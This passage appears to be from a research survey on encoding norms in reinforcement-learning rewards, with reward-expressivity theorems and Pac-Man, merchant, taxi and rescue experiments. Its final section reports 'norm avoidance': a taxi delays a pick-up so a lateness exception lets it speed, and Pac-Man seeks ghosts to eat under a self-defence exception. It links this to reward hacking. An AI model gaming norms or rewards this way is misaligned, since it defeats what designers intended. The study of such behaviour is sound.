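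The designer can solve both problems by recording in the state what the robot did at the last depot. The reward can then penalise a repeated choice directly. However, someone must know in advance which parts of the past matter.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward for a known finite environment or determines that none exists. The algorithm uses linear programming. Given a set of acceptable policies, it only has to compare them with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. The researchers applied it to randomly chosen sets of policies, 200 per setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

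One test of a designed reward used a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35 per cent chance of slipping. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. Q-learning quickly found one of them with the designed reward, but learned slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire.

A task can be expressible by a reward in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. The difficulty of choosing one penalty for every environment is part of this more general problem.

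### Several rewards and other languages

One remedy is to give the agent more than one reward. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, accepts a policy if its total for each reward reaches that reward's lower bound. Two rewards are enough for the depot example. One gives +1 for every charge and the other gives −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first total is 0 if the robot never charges, about 4.7 or 5.3 if it charges at one depot, and 10 if it charges at both. Requiring the first total to be at least 2 and the second to be at least −8 accepts only the two correct policies, which charge at exactly one depot.

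Miura proves that this method can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy produces the same expected visits to states and actions as an unacceptable one. The method never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies. That limit can be large, since an agent with 20 states and two actions has more than a million deterministic policies, but one reward can often exclude many at once.

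Randomised policies can meet the bounds and still break the norm. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at every depot to decide whether to charge. On average, it charges as often at each depot as a robot that picks one of the two acceptable policies at random and keeps to it. Its totals therefore meet both bounds, although on about half its rounds it charges at both depots or neither. Lower bounds on totals can limit how often the robot charges, but not its pattern of charging.

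*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, including Markov rewards, several rewards at once and the temporal logic LTL. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it checks whether the first formalism can express every ordering of policies that the second can.

LTL and Markov rewards can each express something the other can't. If a job never ends, a policy that enters the pavement with a one-in-a-million probability at every step will almost certainly violate "always off the pavement" eventually. Reducing that probability to zero raises the chance of compliance from 0 to 1. A discounted reward can't jump like this, because a slight change in the policy changes it only slightly. But an LTL formula is either true or false of each run, so it can't rank (a) above (c) and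 (c) above (d), as the robot's norms do.

Probability thresholds are another problem. Suppose a designer wants an agent to stay off the pavement with probability at least 0.75 and is indifferent to anything above that. No assignment of values to complete runs can express this norm, because maximising expected value would push the probability higher. Applying a threshold after averaging can express it. The most expressive formalisms can reproduce very complicated orderings, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them in general, and they found no formalism that was both dominant in expressive power and easy to optimise.

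### Five conditions on a ranking

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as a notation whose meaning is a preference ordering. A single reward value, such as 7, has no meaning on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing when they produce the same ordering. In these terms, the meaning of a norm is a betterness ranking, and a designer wants to know which rankings reward functions can express.

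The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They start with preferences between probability distributions over histories, the sequences of observations and actions that an agent experiences. A Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, represents the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

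- Completeness: of any two distributions, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
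- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step to the beginning of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four axioms are those of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. They already guarantee that a reward function exists, but the reward may depend on the whole history. The fifth axiom makes the reward Markov. The theorem has a computer-checked proof.

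Several of the norms discussed so far break one of these axioms:

| Norm or ranking | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|
| the council and the hospital disagree, which leaves gaps | completeness |
| arrival times within five minutes of each other tie | transitivity |
| stay off the pavement with probability at least 0.5, then maximise reward | independence |
| satisfy the norms first, then maximise reward | continuity |
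| charge at exactly one depot | temporal γ-indifference |

In the third row, getting (a) for certain is better than getting (d) for certain, because (d) violates the norm. The preference reverses when each is mixed half and half with (a). The first mixture is still (a) and earns 8, but the second is an even chance of (a) or (d), which just meets the threshold and earns 9. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained MDPs in general and show that these can also break continuity.

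In the last row, charging at the second depot is better if the robot didn't charge at the first and worse if it did. So adding an earlier step can reverse a preference, but multiplying the preference's strength by a positive number or zero can't.

The theorem doesn't show that a norm which breaks an axiom is irrational. Gaps between the rankings of two legitimate authorities seem reasonable, and a designer who fills them in to get a reward function makes a decision that neither authority made. The case for the continuity axiom is also weaker when some outcomes are strictly forbidden.

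### Strict priority and continuity

Under the robot's norms with lexicographic priority, (a) is better than (b), and (b) is better than (d). Continuity requires some mixture of (a) and (d) to be as good as (b). But a mixture with any chance of (d) has more expected violations than (b), so it is worse. A mixture with no chance of (d) is just (a), which is better. No mixture is therefore equal to (b), and continuity fails.

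A penalty always creates a break-even point. Suppose the robot takes (d) with probability q and (a) otherwise. With a penalty of p above 1, it does better than (b) whenever q is less than 3/(2(p − 1)), which is about 1.5 per cent for a penalty of 100. At that penalty, a robot that takes (d) one time in a hundred scores 6.02 on average, while a robot that always delivers late by road scores 5. Raising the penalty lowers the break-even point but never removes it.

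*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that no Markov reward reproduces a lexicographic ordering of all policies, except in degenerate cases such as two rewards that always agree. If any single Markov reward reproduces an ordering of policies based on several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. For the robot, that weighted sum is a reward with a fixed penalty, so a more complex Markov reward wouldn't help where every fixed penalty fails.

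Skalse and Abate think a reward function must rank all policies correctly, even if a large penalty already picks out the right deterministic one, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. They point out that requiring only the best policy to be right makes the problem trivial. A designer can make any deterministic policy maximise reward, for instance by giving 1 point whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes, but must already have the policy to write that reward.

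No numerical score can reproduce the robot's lexicographic ordering. Suppose one did. For each probability q below 1, there is a policy that takes (d) with probability q and otherwise (a), and another that takes (d) with probability q and otherwise (b). They have equal expected violations, but the first earns more reward, so it has a higher score, and the two scores mark the ends of an interval. Intervals for different values of q can't overlap, because both policies with the smaller q rank above both with the larger one. Each interval therefore contains a different fraction, but there are more possible values of q than fractions, which is a contradiction. Subramani and colleagues use the same fact about lexicographic orderings to show that some objectives have no real-valued representation.

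In the 1950s, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not necessarily continuity, its utilities are lists of numbers rather than single numbers, and the lists are compared lexicographically. The agent still maximises expected utility, but a later entry matters only when the expected values of all earlier entries tie.

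*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this theorem to agents that act step by step. It adds the axiom that past events don't affect preferences about the future, except for terminal events, after which nothing matters. The utility of a sequence of events is then the reward for the first event, a list of numbers, plus a transformed version of the utility of the rest. In the transformation, higher-priority entries can affect lower-priority ones, but not the reverse.

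Hausner's theorem leaves open how long the list has to be. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if exactly one kind of outcome is "infinitely bad", meaning that any chance of it is worse than every safe alternative, and if preferences among safe outcomes are continuous. The first number is the probability of safety minus 1, and the second is the expected utility from safe outcomes.

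They also prove that in a finite lexicographic MDP, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is best from every starting state. Constrained MDPs lack this guarantee. As an earlier example showed, an agent with a 10 per cent risk allowance may have to randomise to use all of it.

The proof assumes that every entry is discounted, but the probability of staying safe forever is not. The result still holds for an agent with a single "never reach an unsafe state" norm and a discounted reward. We can delete every action that lowers the best achievable probability of safety. Any policy that uses only the remaining actions is as safe as possible, so the agent then only has to maximize its discounted reward using those actions.

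Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice, and that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. This is consistent with the penalty argument. Lexicographic priority is most useful to a designer who wants to state the norm once and doesn't know where the agent will work.

### Restating duties as maximisation

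Moral philosophers have a similar debate about whether every theory of duty amounts to maximising some ranking of outcomes. They call restating a theory in this way consequentialising. Nair (2019), in *Fault Lines in Ethical Theory*, gives the example of Mac, who can stop two other people from each committing a murder, but only by murdering an innocent person. Many people think that Mac must not do it, although one murder seems better than two. A consequentialiser can reply that the outcome in which Mac murders nobody is the better one. In general, when a theory forbids an act, consequentialisers look for a ranking on which that act doesn't have the best outcome.

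The reply depends on what counts as an outcome. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses "consequentialist" for a reward that depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that produced it. If the robot's outcome is just its arrival time, such a reward is the same for a punctual trip by road as for one along the pavement. Philosophers who consequentialise usually count everything that happens as part of the outcome, including the act itself, so a complete trip is an outcome in their sense.

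With outcomes this detailed, we can easily restate one agent's duties in one situation as a ranking. As long as the duties don't conflict, we rank the outcomes that fulfil all of them above the rest. But this is circular, as described earlier, because the ranking comes from the norm it is supposed to explain. A reward for following a given policy is uninformative for the same reason.

The restatement must also say which outcomes to compare. On the standard version that Nair discusses, you ought to do something exactly when what would happen if you did it is better than what would happen if you didn't. The wedding guest who would behave badly then ought to decline the invitation and also ought to accept and behave well, but can't do both. To rule out such conflicts by adjusting the ranking, we would have to assume that no outcome without an act ever falls between two outcomes with it. That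 is implausible, since reading nothing is better than reading a terrible book but worse than reading a good one. The definition in terms of best outcomes avoids the conflict by comparing the best outcome in which the guest accepts with the best in which the guest declines.

Adjusting the ranking doesn't help in a case with two agents. Suppose that if Mary doesn't commit a murder, John will, and if John doesn't, Mary will. The only two possible outcomes are that Mary murders or that John does, and we want to say that each person ought not to murder. If one outcome is better, the standard version obliges the person who murders in that outcome to do so. If the outcomes tie, neither person has a duty to refrain. Nair credits this argument essentially to the philosopher Campbell Brown.

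The usual solution is to give each agent a separate ranking, so that Mary's ranking puts murders by Mary last and John's puts murders by John last. Designers can easily do this for a fleet of robots by giving each robot its own reward. A robot that loses points only for its own pavement trips won't drive on the pavement to prevent two other robots from doing so, as it would if it lost points for every robot's trips.

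Separate rankings also have a drawback. Suppose each of two robots can make one short trip along the pavement to remove an obstacle that would otherwise force the other onto the pavement twice. Whatever the other robot does, each commits one violation fewer by not helping. If each is penalised only for its own violations, neither will help and each will commit two violations, whereas each would have committed only one if both had helped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both robots end up worse off by their own rankings. Nair argues that if every agent ought to prefer one outcome to another, then the first is better, and that standard consequentialism can't reproduce duties with this structure.

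## How well do trained agents comply with explicit norms?

A designer can write a norm as an explicit rule, rather than make it part of the reward, and have a separate program check the agent's actions against it. The program can block forbidden actions while the agent is working, or signal each violation during training. Researchers have tried both in versions of the arcade game Pac-Man and in other small simulated worlds.

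### Blocking forbidden actions

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced a "normative supervisor" in 2021. It works alongside an agent that has already finished training. At every step:

1. The agent passes on a description of its situation and a list of possible actions.
2. The supervisor translates these, together with the designer's norms, into defeasible deontic logic. In this logic, a rule can give way to an exception or to a conflicting rule with higher priority.
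3. A theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid, and the supervisor removes them from the list.
4. The agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets while two ghosts wander at random. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. In the experiments, a "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts. Because the agent can only move in four directions or stop, the designer also has to write norms that define which actions count as eating. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is close enough to end up in the same cell. The supervisor blocks any move that might lead to eating a ghost.

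When no action complies with the norms, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It treats each action in turn as obligatory and counts the norms that agree with this, minus the norms that conflict with it. It keeps the actions with the highest score, and the agent uses its Q-values to break any ties. This ranks violations only crudely, because every norm counts equally and two trivial violations therefore score worse than one serious violation.

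In the first tests, an agent that had learned to eat ghosts ate about 1.7 of them per game on its own and none in 100 games with the supervisor. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, then trained the agent for longer and ran 1,000 games per test:

| Norms enforced | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
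| none | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| don't eat ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| also avoid the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| also avoid the whole area around them | 0% | −175 | 0 |

In the second row, the supervisor prevents about 98 per cent of the violations without making the agent lose more often. The score falls mainly because the agent eats fewer ghosts, which are worth up to 800 points a game. The theorem prover takes about a millisecond per decision on average.

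The agent still ate about 43 ghosts in those 1,000 games. Neufeld and colleagues proved that only two kinds of position leave Pac-Man without a compliant action: a passage with a scared ghost on each side, and a dead end with a scared ghost at the entrance. Nearly all the violations in their logs happened in passages. When the norm protected only one of the two ghosts, so that Pac-Man could escape a passage by eating the other, the agent ate no protected ghosts in 1,000 games.

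The supervisor can't keep the agent out of such traps because it looks only one step ahead. The last two rows of the table show what happened when the designers tried stricter norms. If Pac-Man never eats a power pellet, the ghosts never become scared, so it never eats a ghost. It could still win in theory, but its policy was trained without this norm and kept choosing moves that the supervisor blocked. The next best move was sometimes to stop, so Pac-Man could stay in one place until a ghost ate it. The strictest norm also put some of the food out of reach, which made winning impossible.

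The supervisor handles contrary-to-duty norms. In one test, the designers added a norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must stand still while doing so. They then gave the supervisor a position from their logs where every action violated the vegan norm, and it recommended only stopping. It could similarly require the delivery robot to warn people once it is on the pavement.

Another change gave Pac-Man permission to eat ghosts for the rest of the game after a first violation. With this change, the agent committed 55 violations in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. The experimenters think the additional rewards had the unwelcome effect of teaching it to get into situations where it had to eat a ghost.

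### Learning from violations

Suppose a self-driving car plans a route along a private road that it is not allowed to enter. A supervisor stops the car at the entrance, and it has to turn back. If the car had learned about the prohibition in training, it would have chosen another route from the start.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a theorem prover during training. The agent receives its usual reward and a separate signal, which is −1 if the prover can show that the norms forbid the chosen action and 0 otherwise. It learns one set of Q-values for reward and another for violations. When it acts, it can combine them in a weighted sum or give strict priority to avoiding violations. Under strict priority, the size of the penalty makes no difference, because multiplying every penalty by the same positive number doesn't change which policies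 have the smallest total penalty.

The test used a five-by-three grid with one ghost, 9,000 training games and 1,000 test games. This time the designer wrote a more abstract norm requiring Pac-Man to be benevolent. Further norms stated that eating a person is not benevolent and that a blue ghost counts as a person. The weighted sum and strict priority led to the same policy, so the table doesn't separate them.

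| Trained on violations? | Supervisor at run time? | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| yes | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| no | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Training on violations removed five sixths of them but left the agent far from compliant. The supervisor alone removed them all, but the agent then lost more than half its games. Combining the two produced the most wins and the highest score, with a single violation. That violation occurred when Pac-Man reached the power pellet and the ghost at the same moment. The ghost wasn't yet scared when Pac-Man chose its move, so no norm applied.

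A larger maze has too many states for a table of Q-values, so the agent estimated the values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts nearby. With a weighted sum, the agent ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games when trained on violations, about 43 with the supervisor alone, and 21 with both. Training probably helped here because the agent could learn to avoid some of the traps.

The choice of features also limited which norms the agent could learn. When Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, the agent still avoided both, because its features didn't include colour. After Neufeld added a separate feature for each colour, the agent ate blue ghosts freely, but it also ate 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. The supervisor alone allowed no orange ghosts to be eaten in the same test, since it works from the norms and the ghosts' actual positions.

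### When some violation is unavoidable

A signal of −1 for any forbidden action doesn't distinguish a bad action from a worse one. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, shows the effect of this in a game about a travelling merchant. The merchant collects wood and ore and carries them across a map to a market. It ought to stay out of areas with bandits, but if bandits attack it there, it ought to negotiate by giving up its goods.

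On the test map, the merchant has to pass through one dangerous area and can avoid another. After training with the simple signal, it took the right route but fought the bandits instead of negotiating. Fighting and negotiating carried the same penalty because the merchant violated the first norm either way, and fighting let it keep its goods.

Neufeld's solution is to count violations. The merchant violates one norm by negotiating in the dangerous area and two by fighting there. In each state, the agent now chooses in three steps:

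1. It keeps the actions with the best long-term Q-value for compliance.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions that violate the fewest norms immediately.
3. Among these, it takes the one with the highest Q-value for reward.

With this rule, the merchant gives up its goods in the first dangerous area and avoids the second.

The order of the steps matters because an action that complies now may lead to unavoidable violations later. But the Q-value in the first step counts non-compliant moments, not the number of violations in each. Ignoring discounting, an agent that follows the rule would therefore choose one moment with five violations over two moments with one violation each. A designer who cares about the total number of violations could penalize the agent for each one from the start.

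The 2024 version also corrects the definition of a violation. The original supervisor excluded only actions that it could prove forbidden, which caused problems when an agent could fulfil an obligation in several ways. Suppose the merchant can negotiate either by giving up its goods or by singing. The old translation would make each action obligatory, and since the merchant can do only one thing at a time, each would also be forbidden. Under the new definition, a violation occurs when something is obligatory and the prover can't show that it is the case. The prover can show that the merchant is negotiating if it takes either action, so neither is a violation.

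The theorem prover is a burden during training, which can take thousands or millions of games. Neufeld proposes computing the number of violations in advance for each combination of relevant facts and actions, so the agent only has to look it up.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni tried to avoid using a theorem prover during learning by translating norms into the temporal logic LTL (*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*). They first proved that no LTL formula can behave exactly like an obligation. If a formula were true of exactly the runs that comply with an obligation, its negation would have to represent the absence of that obligation, which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so a compliant run would have to satisfy both the formula and its negation, which is impossible.

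They therefore settle for a formula that picks out the compliant runs, as Alechina and colleagues had done. Their algorithm uses the prover to check every combination of facts for violations, then produces a formula that prohibits entering any state with a violation. Existing methods for safe learning can then use the formula. The number of combinations doubles with each additional fact, so 20 facts give more than a million.

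A state also doesn't include the action the agent takes in it. If a car ought to stop at a red light, the algorithm treats every state with a red light as a violation, even if the car is about to stop. Neufeld and colleagues add information about actions to deal with this, but contrary-to-duty norms remain a problem.

Normative restraining bolts, a design from 2024, treat a norm as the statement "if this is not done, a violation follows", much as Anderson did in the 1950s. The violation can then appear in a formula, so another norm can depend on it.

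### Fewest violations first, then reward

Alcaraz uses strict priority in a system for a self-driving taxi. During training, models of the taxi company and the police supply arguments about whether each norm applies. For example, a taxi may normally stop on the road to pick someone up, but not if there is a parking space nearby. The system subtracts one point for every norm that applies and that the taxi violates. After training, the taxi no longer needs these models. It relies on its two sets of Q-values and selects an action as follows:

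1. It lists the actions available in its current state.
2. It keeps those with the fewest expected violations.
3. It takes the one with the highest expected reward among those that remain, choosing at random if several tie.

In Alcaraz's example, a customer is standing by the road, close to a parking space, in a street with a limit of 50 km/h.

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
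| stop on the road | 1 | 100 |
| drive on at 30 km/h | 0 | 40 |
| drive on at 50 km/h | 0 | 60 |
| drive on at 70 km/h | 1 | 80 |

Only 30 and 50 km/h remain after the second step, and 50 km/h earns more, so the taxi drives to the parking space at the speed limit. The same rule would still select an action if every action led to at least one violation, so it needs no separate procedure for choosing the lesser evil.

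The two sets of Q-values have to assume the same future behaviour. Suppose a taxi can turn left or right without violating a norm. If it turns left, it could later earn 100 points by violating a norm or 1 point by complying. If it turns right, it could later earn 5 points by complying. Standard Q-learning updates the reward estimate using the highest reward available later, so it values turning left at 100. The taxi turns left, then complies with the norm and earns 1. To avoid this, the update has to use the later action that the taxi would choose. Neufeld proved in 2022 that if a fully compliant policy exists, strict priority earns as much as any such policy can, but this holds only when the reward estimates assume continued compliance.

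Discounting can also distort the violation estimates. At a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 60 steps away counts as about 0.55 of a violation now, so an agent could lower its estimate by delaying a violation it can't avoid. Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations in tasks that end, although the taxi experiments used 0.99.

The experiments used a ten-by-ten grid of road, pavement and walls. The taxi could move in four directions at two speeds. It earned 100 points for delivering a passenger and lost up to 1 point per step. Three norms prohibited being on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. One passenger waited on the road and another at a parking space, where the taxi lost 5 points for picking someone up.

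After 2 million training steps, which took about ten minutes on a laptop, the taxi had learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without one. It couldn't tell exactly when morning would end and its shift would begin, so it stepped back once instead of collecting its passenger, which lost it the other 2 points.

In a variant with no time penalty before the pick-up and a bonus for collecting a passenger, the taxi earned the full 140.5 points without a violation. It did this partly by waiting until evening, when an exception allowed it to speed. In another variant, a simulated human operator sometimes enforced the speed limit despite the exception, and the taxi learned to obey in those cases too.

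These results are good, but each final score comes from a single run of the trained policy. The tasks are also unusually favourable to strict priority, because the taxi can complete them without any violation. If its violation estimates start at zero, any action that leaves a fully compliant way to continue keeps an estimate of exactly zero throughout training. All such actions tie, so the taxi can choose between them by reward.

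### Near-ties

Exact ties are much less common when every action carries some risk. Suppose two actions have the same true value for compliance, but the agent estimates them at 0.999 and 0.998 because training hasn't fully converged. An agent that gives compliance strict priority will reject the second action, even if it earns far more reward. A little more training might reverse the choice. The agent's behavior therefore depends on random errors in its estimates, even though it appears to follow the norm strictly.

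Better estimates would remove the noise, but strict priority would still put the smallest real difference in risk ahead of any reward. In Neufeld's larger Pac-Man maze, for example, an agent using strict priority and feature-based estimates complied perfectly but never played the game. It stayed where it started because it could not violate the norm there.

Alcaraz's remedy is a tolerance. The agent finds the action with the fewest expected violations, keeps every action within a fixed margin of it, and then maximises reward. The thesis illustrates this with three actions:

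| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

Under strict priority, the agent keeps only a and gets a reward of 10. With a margin of 0.3, it keeps a and c, then takes c for a reward of 15. It excludes b, despite the higher reward, because b's one expected violation is well outside the margin.

"Within the margin" is not a transitive relation. If we add an action d with 0.4 expected violations and a reward of 18, then a and c are within 0.3 of each other, and so are c and d, but a and d are not. With all four actions available, the agent still takes c. If a becomes unavailable, c has the fewest expected violations, so the limit rises to 0.5 and the agent takes d. It has switched to an action with more expected violations because it lost an option it wasn't going to use. The five-minute tolerance for late deliveries had the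 same flaw.

Alcaraz also suggests setting the margin as a percentage of the distance between the best and worst actions. At 10 per cent, the limit in the table is 0.1 expected violations (the thesis has a sign error here), so only action a remains. But adding a much worse option would make the agent less careful. If it could also take an action with five expected violations, the margin would grow to 0.5 and the agent would take c.

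A fixed threshold avoids both problems. If the agent keeps every action with at most 0.3 expected violations, it takes c whether or not a is available, and terrible options don't affect its choice. Neufeld's agents use such a rule with a threshold of zero, which is the same as strict priority. But when every action exceeds the threshold, the agent in the version Alcaraz describes keeps only the action with the fewest expected violations, so noise can again determine which action it takes.

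Violations within the tolerance can also add up over time. The violation estimates in standard Q-learning assume that the agent will violate as little as possible after its next action, so the agent gets the full margin again at every step. If it takes an action like c in each of 20 decisions, it can expect four violations in total without ever exceeding its margin of 0.3.

Alcaraz tested the tolerance on a map where a single pavement cell offered the taxi a useful short cut. According to the thesis, a margin of 1 "could tolerate one violation", and the tolerant taxi did cut across the pavement once, for a higher reward. The thesis also describes the strict taxi as staying "on the pavement", but this is almost certainly a slip for "road", since the comparison is meant to show that only the tolerant taxi took the short cut. The map was too simple to show how violations add up. Because the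 margin of 1 applied at every step, the taxi could have driven along a whole row of pavement cells, violating the norm in each.

A designer who wants to allow one violation per trip can record the remaining allowance in the state, much as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do for a required probability of safety.

### Agents that plan a rescue

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, September 2026) compared five agents in a simulated search and rescue task. These agents plan with hand-written rules instead of learning from reward, so the comparison shows what agents give up by complying when training plays no part.

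Each agent drives a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones. A user assigns it one victim to reach within 45 units of time. The norm forbids entering a hazard zone and is defined by a ranking of states, in which a state outside a hazard zone is better than an otherwise equivalent one inside. Before each move, a norm-following agent checks whether another possible move leads to a better state and, if so, makes that move instead.

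The first agent ignores the norm and goes straight to its assigned victim. The second also ignores the norm but makes detours to rescue other victims when this increases a utility score. The other three follow the norm. One rescues only the assigned victim, one also makes detours, and the "dutiful" agent makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

The three norm-following agents committed no violations in 1,000 random scenarios. This happened both when crossing a hazard zone cost extra time and when it didn't. The agents' other results differed:

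| Agent | Assigned victim rescued, hazards slow | Assigned victim rescued, hazards not slow |
|---|---|---|
| ignores the norm, no detours | 72.6% | 100% |
| follows the norm, no detours | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

Following the norm improved the rescue rate when hazards slowed the vehicle, because a detour around a hazard often took less time than driving through it. When hazards didn't slow the vehicle, following the norm reduced the rate by 19 percentage points. The second column is the better measure of how much compliance lowers the rescue rate, since the norm no longer helps with the task.

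In that condition, the norm-following agent that made any useful detour rescued its assigned victim only 50.7 per cent of the time. The dutiful agent rescued its assigned victim more often and also rescued more victims overall, averaging 1.54 per scenario against 1.36. Complying with a prohibition therefore wasn't enough to make an agent reliably rescue its assigned victim, and it needed a further rule to do so.

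The zero violations are less impressive than they look because hazard zones don't move, so a vehicle that starts outside one can stay out by checking its next move. In Pac-Man, the ghosts move and can trap Pac-Man, which is why the same one-step check sometimes failed there. The rules in the rescue task also refer directly to victims and hazard zones, so a designer would have to write new rules for any other task.

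All these figures come from small simulated worlds, where an agent chooses among a handful of actions and the program that checks the norms receives exact facts about the agent's position and surroundings. Neufeld and colleagues note that in more complex settings, their supervisor would depend on how accurately the agent perceives the relevant features. A language model that acts by writing free text also has no short list of actions to filter, so we can infer little from the compliance rates of Pac-Man and the taxi about how well such a model would follow the same norms.

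## Can an agent obey a norm and still defeat its purpose?

In the variant where waiting has no penalty, Alcaraz's self-driving taxi delays the pick-up until evening so that it can speed without violating any norm. The speed limit has an exception for taxis that are running late, and any taxi with a passenger in the evening counts as late. Once the passenger is on board, the taxi loses half a point for each fast step instead of one.

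Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, call this norm avoidance. The agent brings about an exception to a norm and then does what the norm would otherwise have forbidden. In another example, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating a ghost earns extra points, so Pac-Man gains by walking up to orange ghosts and eating them.

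People also obey norms in ways that defeat their purpose. Dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because dog owners were allowed to go out for walks. Someone who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, did nothing dubious by walking it.

Alcaraz traces the idea to the holiday cottage example in Prakken and Sergot's *Contrary-to-duty obligations* (1996). The cottage regulations ban fences but require any fence to be white. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty norm, which applies when the ban is broken, not an exception to the ban. If the regulations also allowed a fence when the cottage is by the sea or the owner keeps a dog, an owner who lives inland could buy a dog to qualify for the exception. Deontic logicians later studied which conditions an agent can control.

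In reward hacking, an agent scores well on a flawed reward but does badly at what the designer wanted the reward to measure. The taxi, by contrast, does what it is rewarded for, delivering the passenger, but gets round the speed limit. Whether this norm avoidance is distinct from reward hacking depends on how the designer builds in the norm. If the designer subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward, the penalty is itself a flawed measure of what the norm is for, and norm avoidance is a kind of reward hacking.

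### Who is responsible for the exception?

A norm is defeated when an exception to it holds. An action that the norm would otherwise forbid is then non-compliant, but it isn't a violation. Alcaraz counts such an action as norm avoidance unless the agent has a suitable excuse. There are two possible excuses:

- External causes defeated the norm, and the agent has no way to reach one of its goals that complies with it.
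- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no compliant path would have left the norm in force.

The definition currently requires both excuses, but the benchmark cases below accept a car that has only the first, so the definition should probably say "either".

To apply this, the agent must determine whether it caused the exception. It learns a Q-value for the defeat of each norm, in addition to its Q-values for reward and violations. It is responsible for a defeat if it takes an action when another available action would have made the defeat less likely, so it isn't responsible if every available action makes the defeat equally likely. Once it is responsible, it records this for the rest of the run. For example, a tram that lingers at a stop is responsible for being late, because it could have left on time.

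The update for these Q-values passes back the worst value along the path, rather than adding values over time as it would for ordinary Q-values. A defeated norm produces a signal at every step, so adding the signals would make an agent look more responsible just because it took a longer route.

The test compares chances, not motives, so a tram that waits to help a sick passenger is as responsible for its lateness as one that waits to earn more. A taxi is also responsible if it picks a road with even a slightly higher chance of a traffic jam. When two roads are equally likely to jam, an error in the estimates could change whether the taxi is judged responsible. Two taxis could also make each other late, and neither would be responsible. Alcaraz leaves such collaboration to future work.

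### Three orders of priority

Alcaraz proposes three ways to discourage norm avoidance. Each applies its criteria in strict order of priority.

- **Lex** minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, and then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two criteria before reward. It maximises the number of goals reached and then minimises all non-compliance, whoever defeated the norm.
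- **Lex-O** uses the same order as Lex-C but sometimes forgives non-compliance with norms that the agent defeated. It does so if the agent earlier took the best path to some goal with as few violations as possible, and that path didn't itself involve such non-compliance.

The benchmark has six small cases in which each action has only one possible result. In the energy cases, an agent may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. The tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is behind schedule.

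| Case | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An obstacle blocks a car's only road | use the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a detour | take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3. An agent could take less energy so that it may buy more | take the optimal amount and don't buy | no | yes | yes | yes |
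| 4. An agent could take less energy to share with neighbours, which is also a goal | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| 5. A tram could wait for more passengers and then speed | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. As in case 5, but serving a busy stop is also a goal | wait, keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

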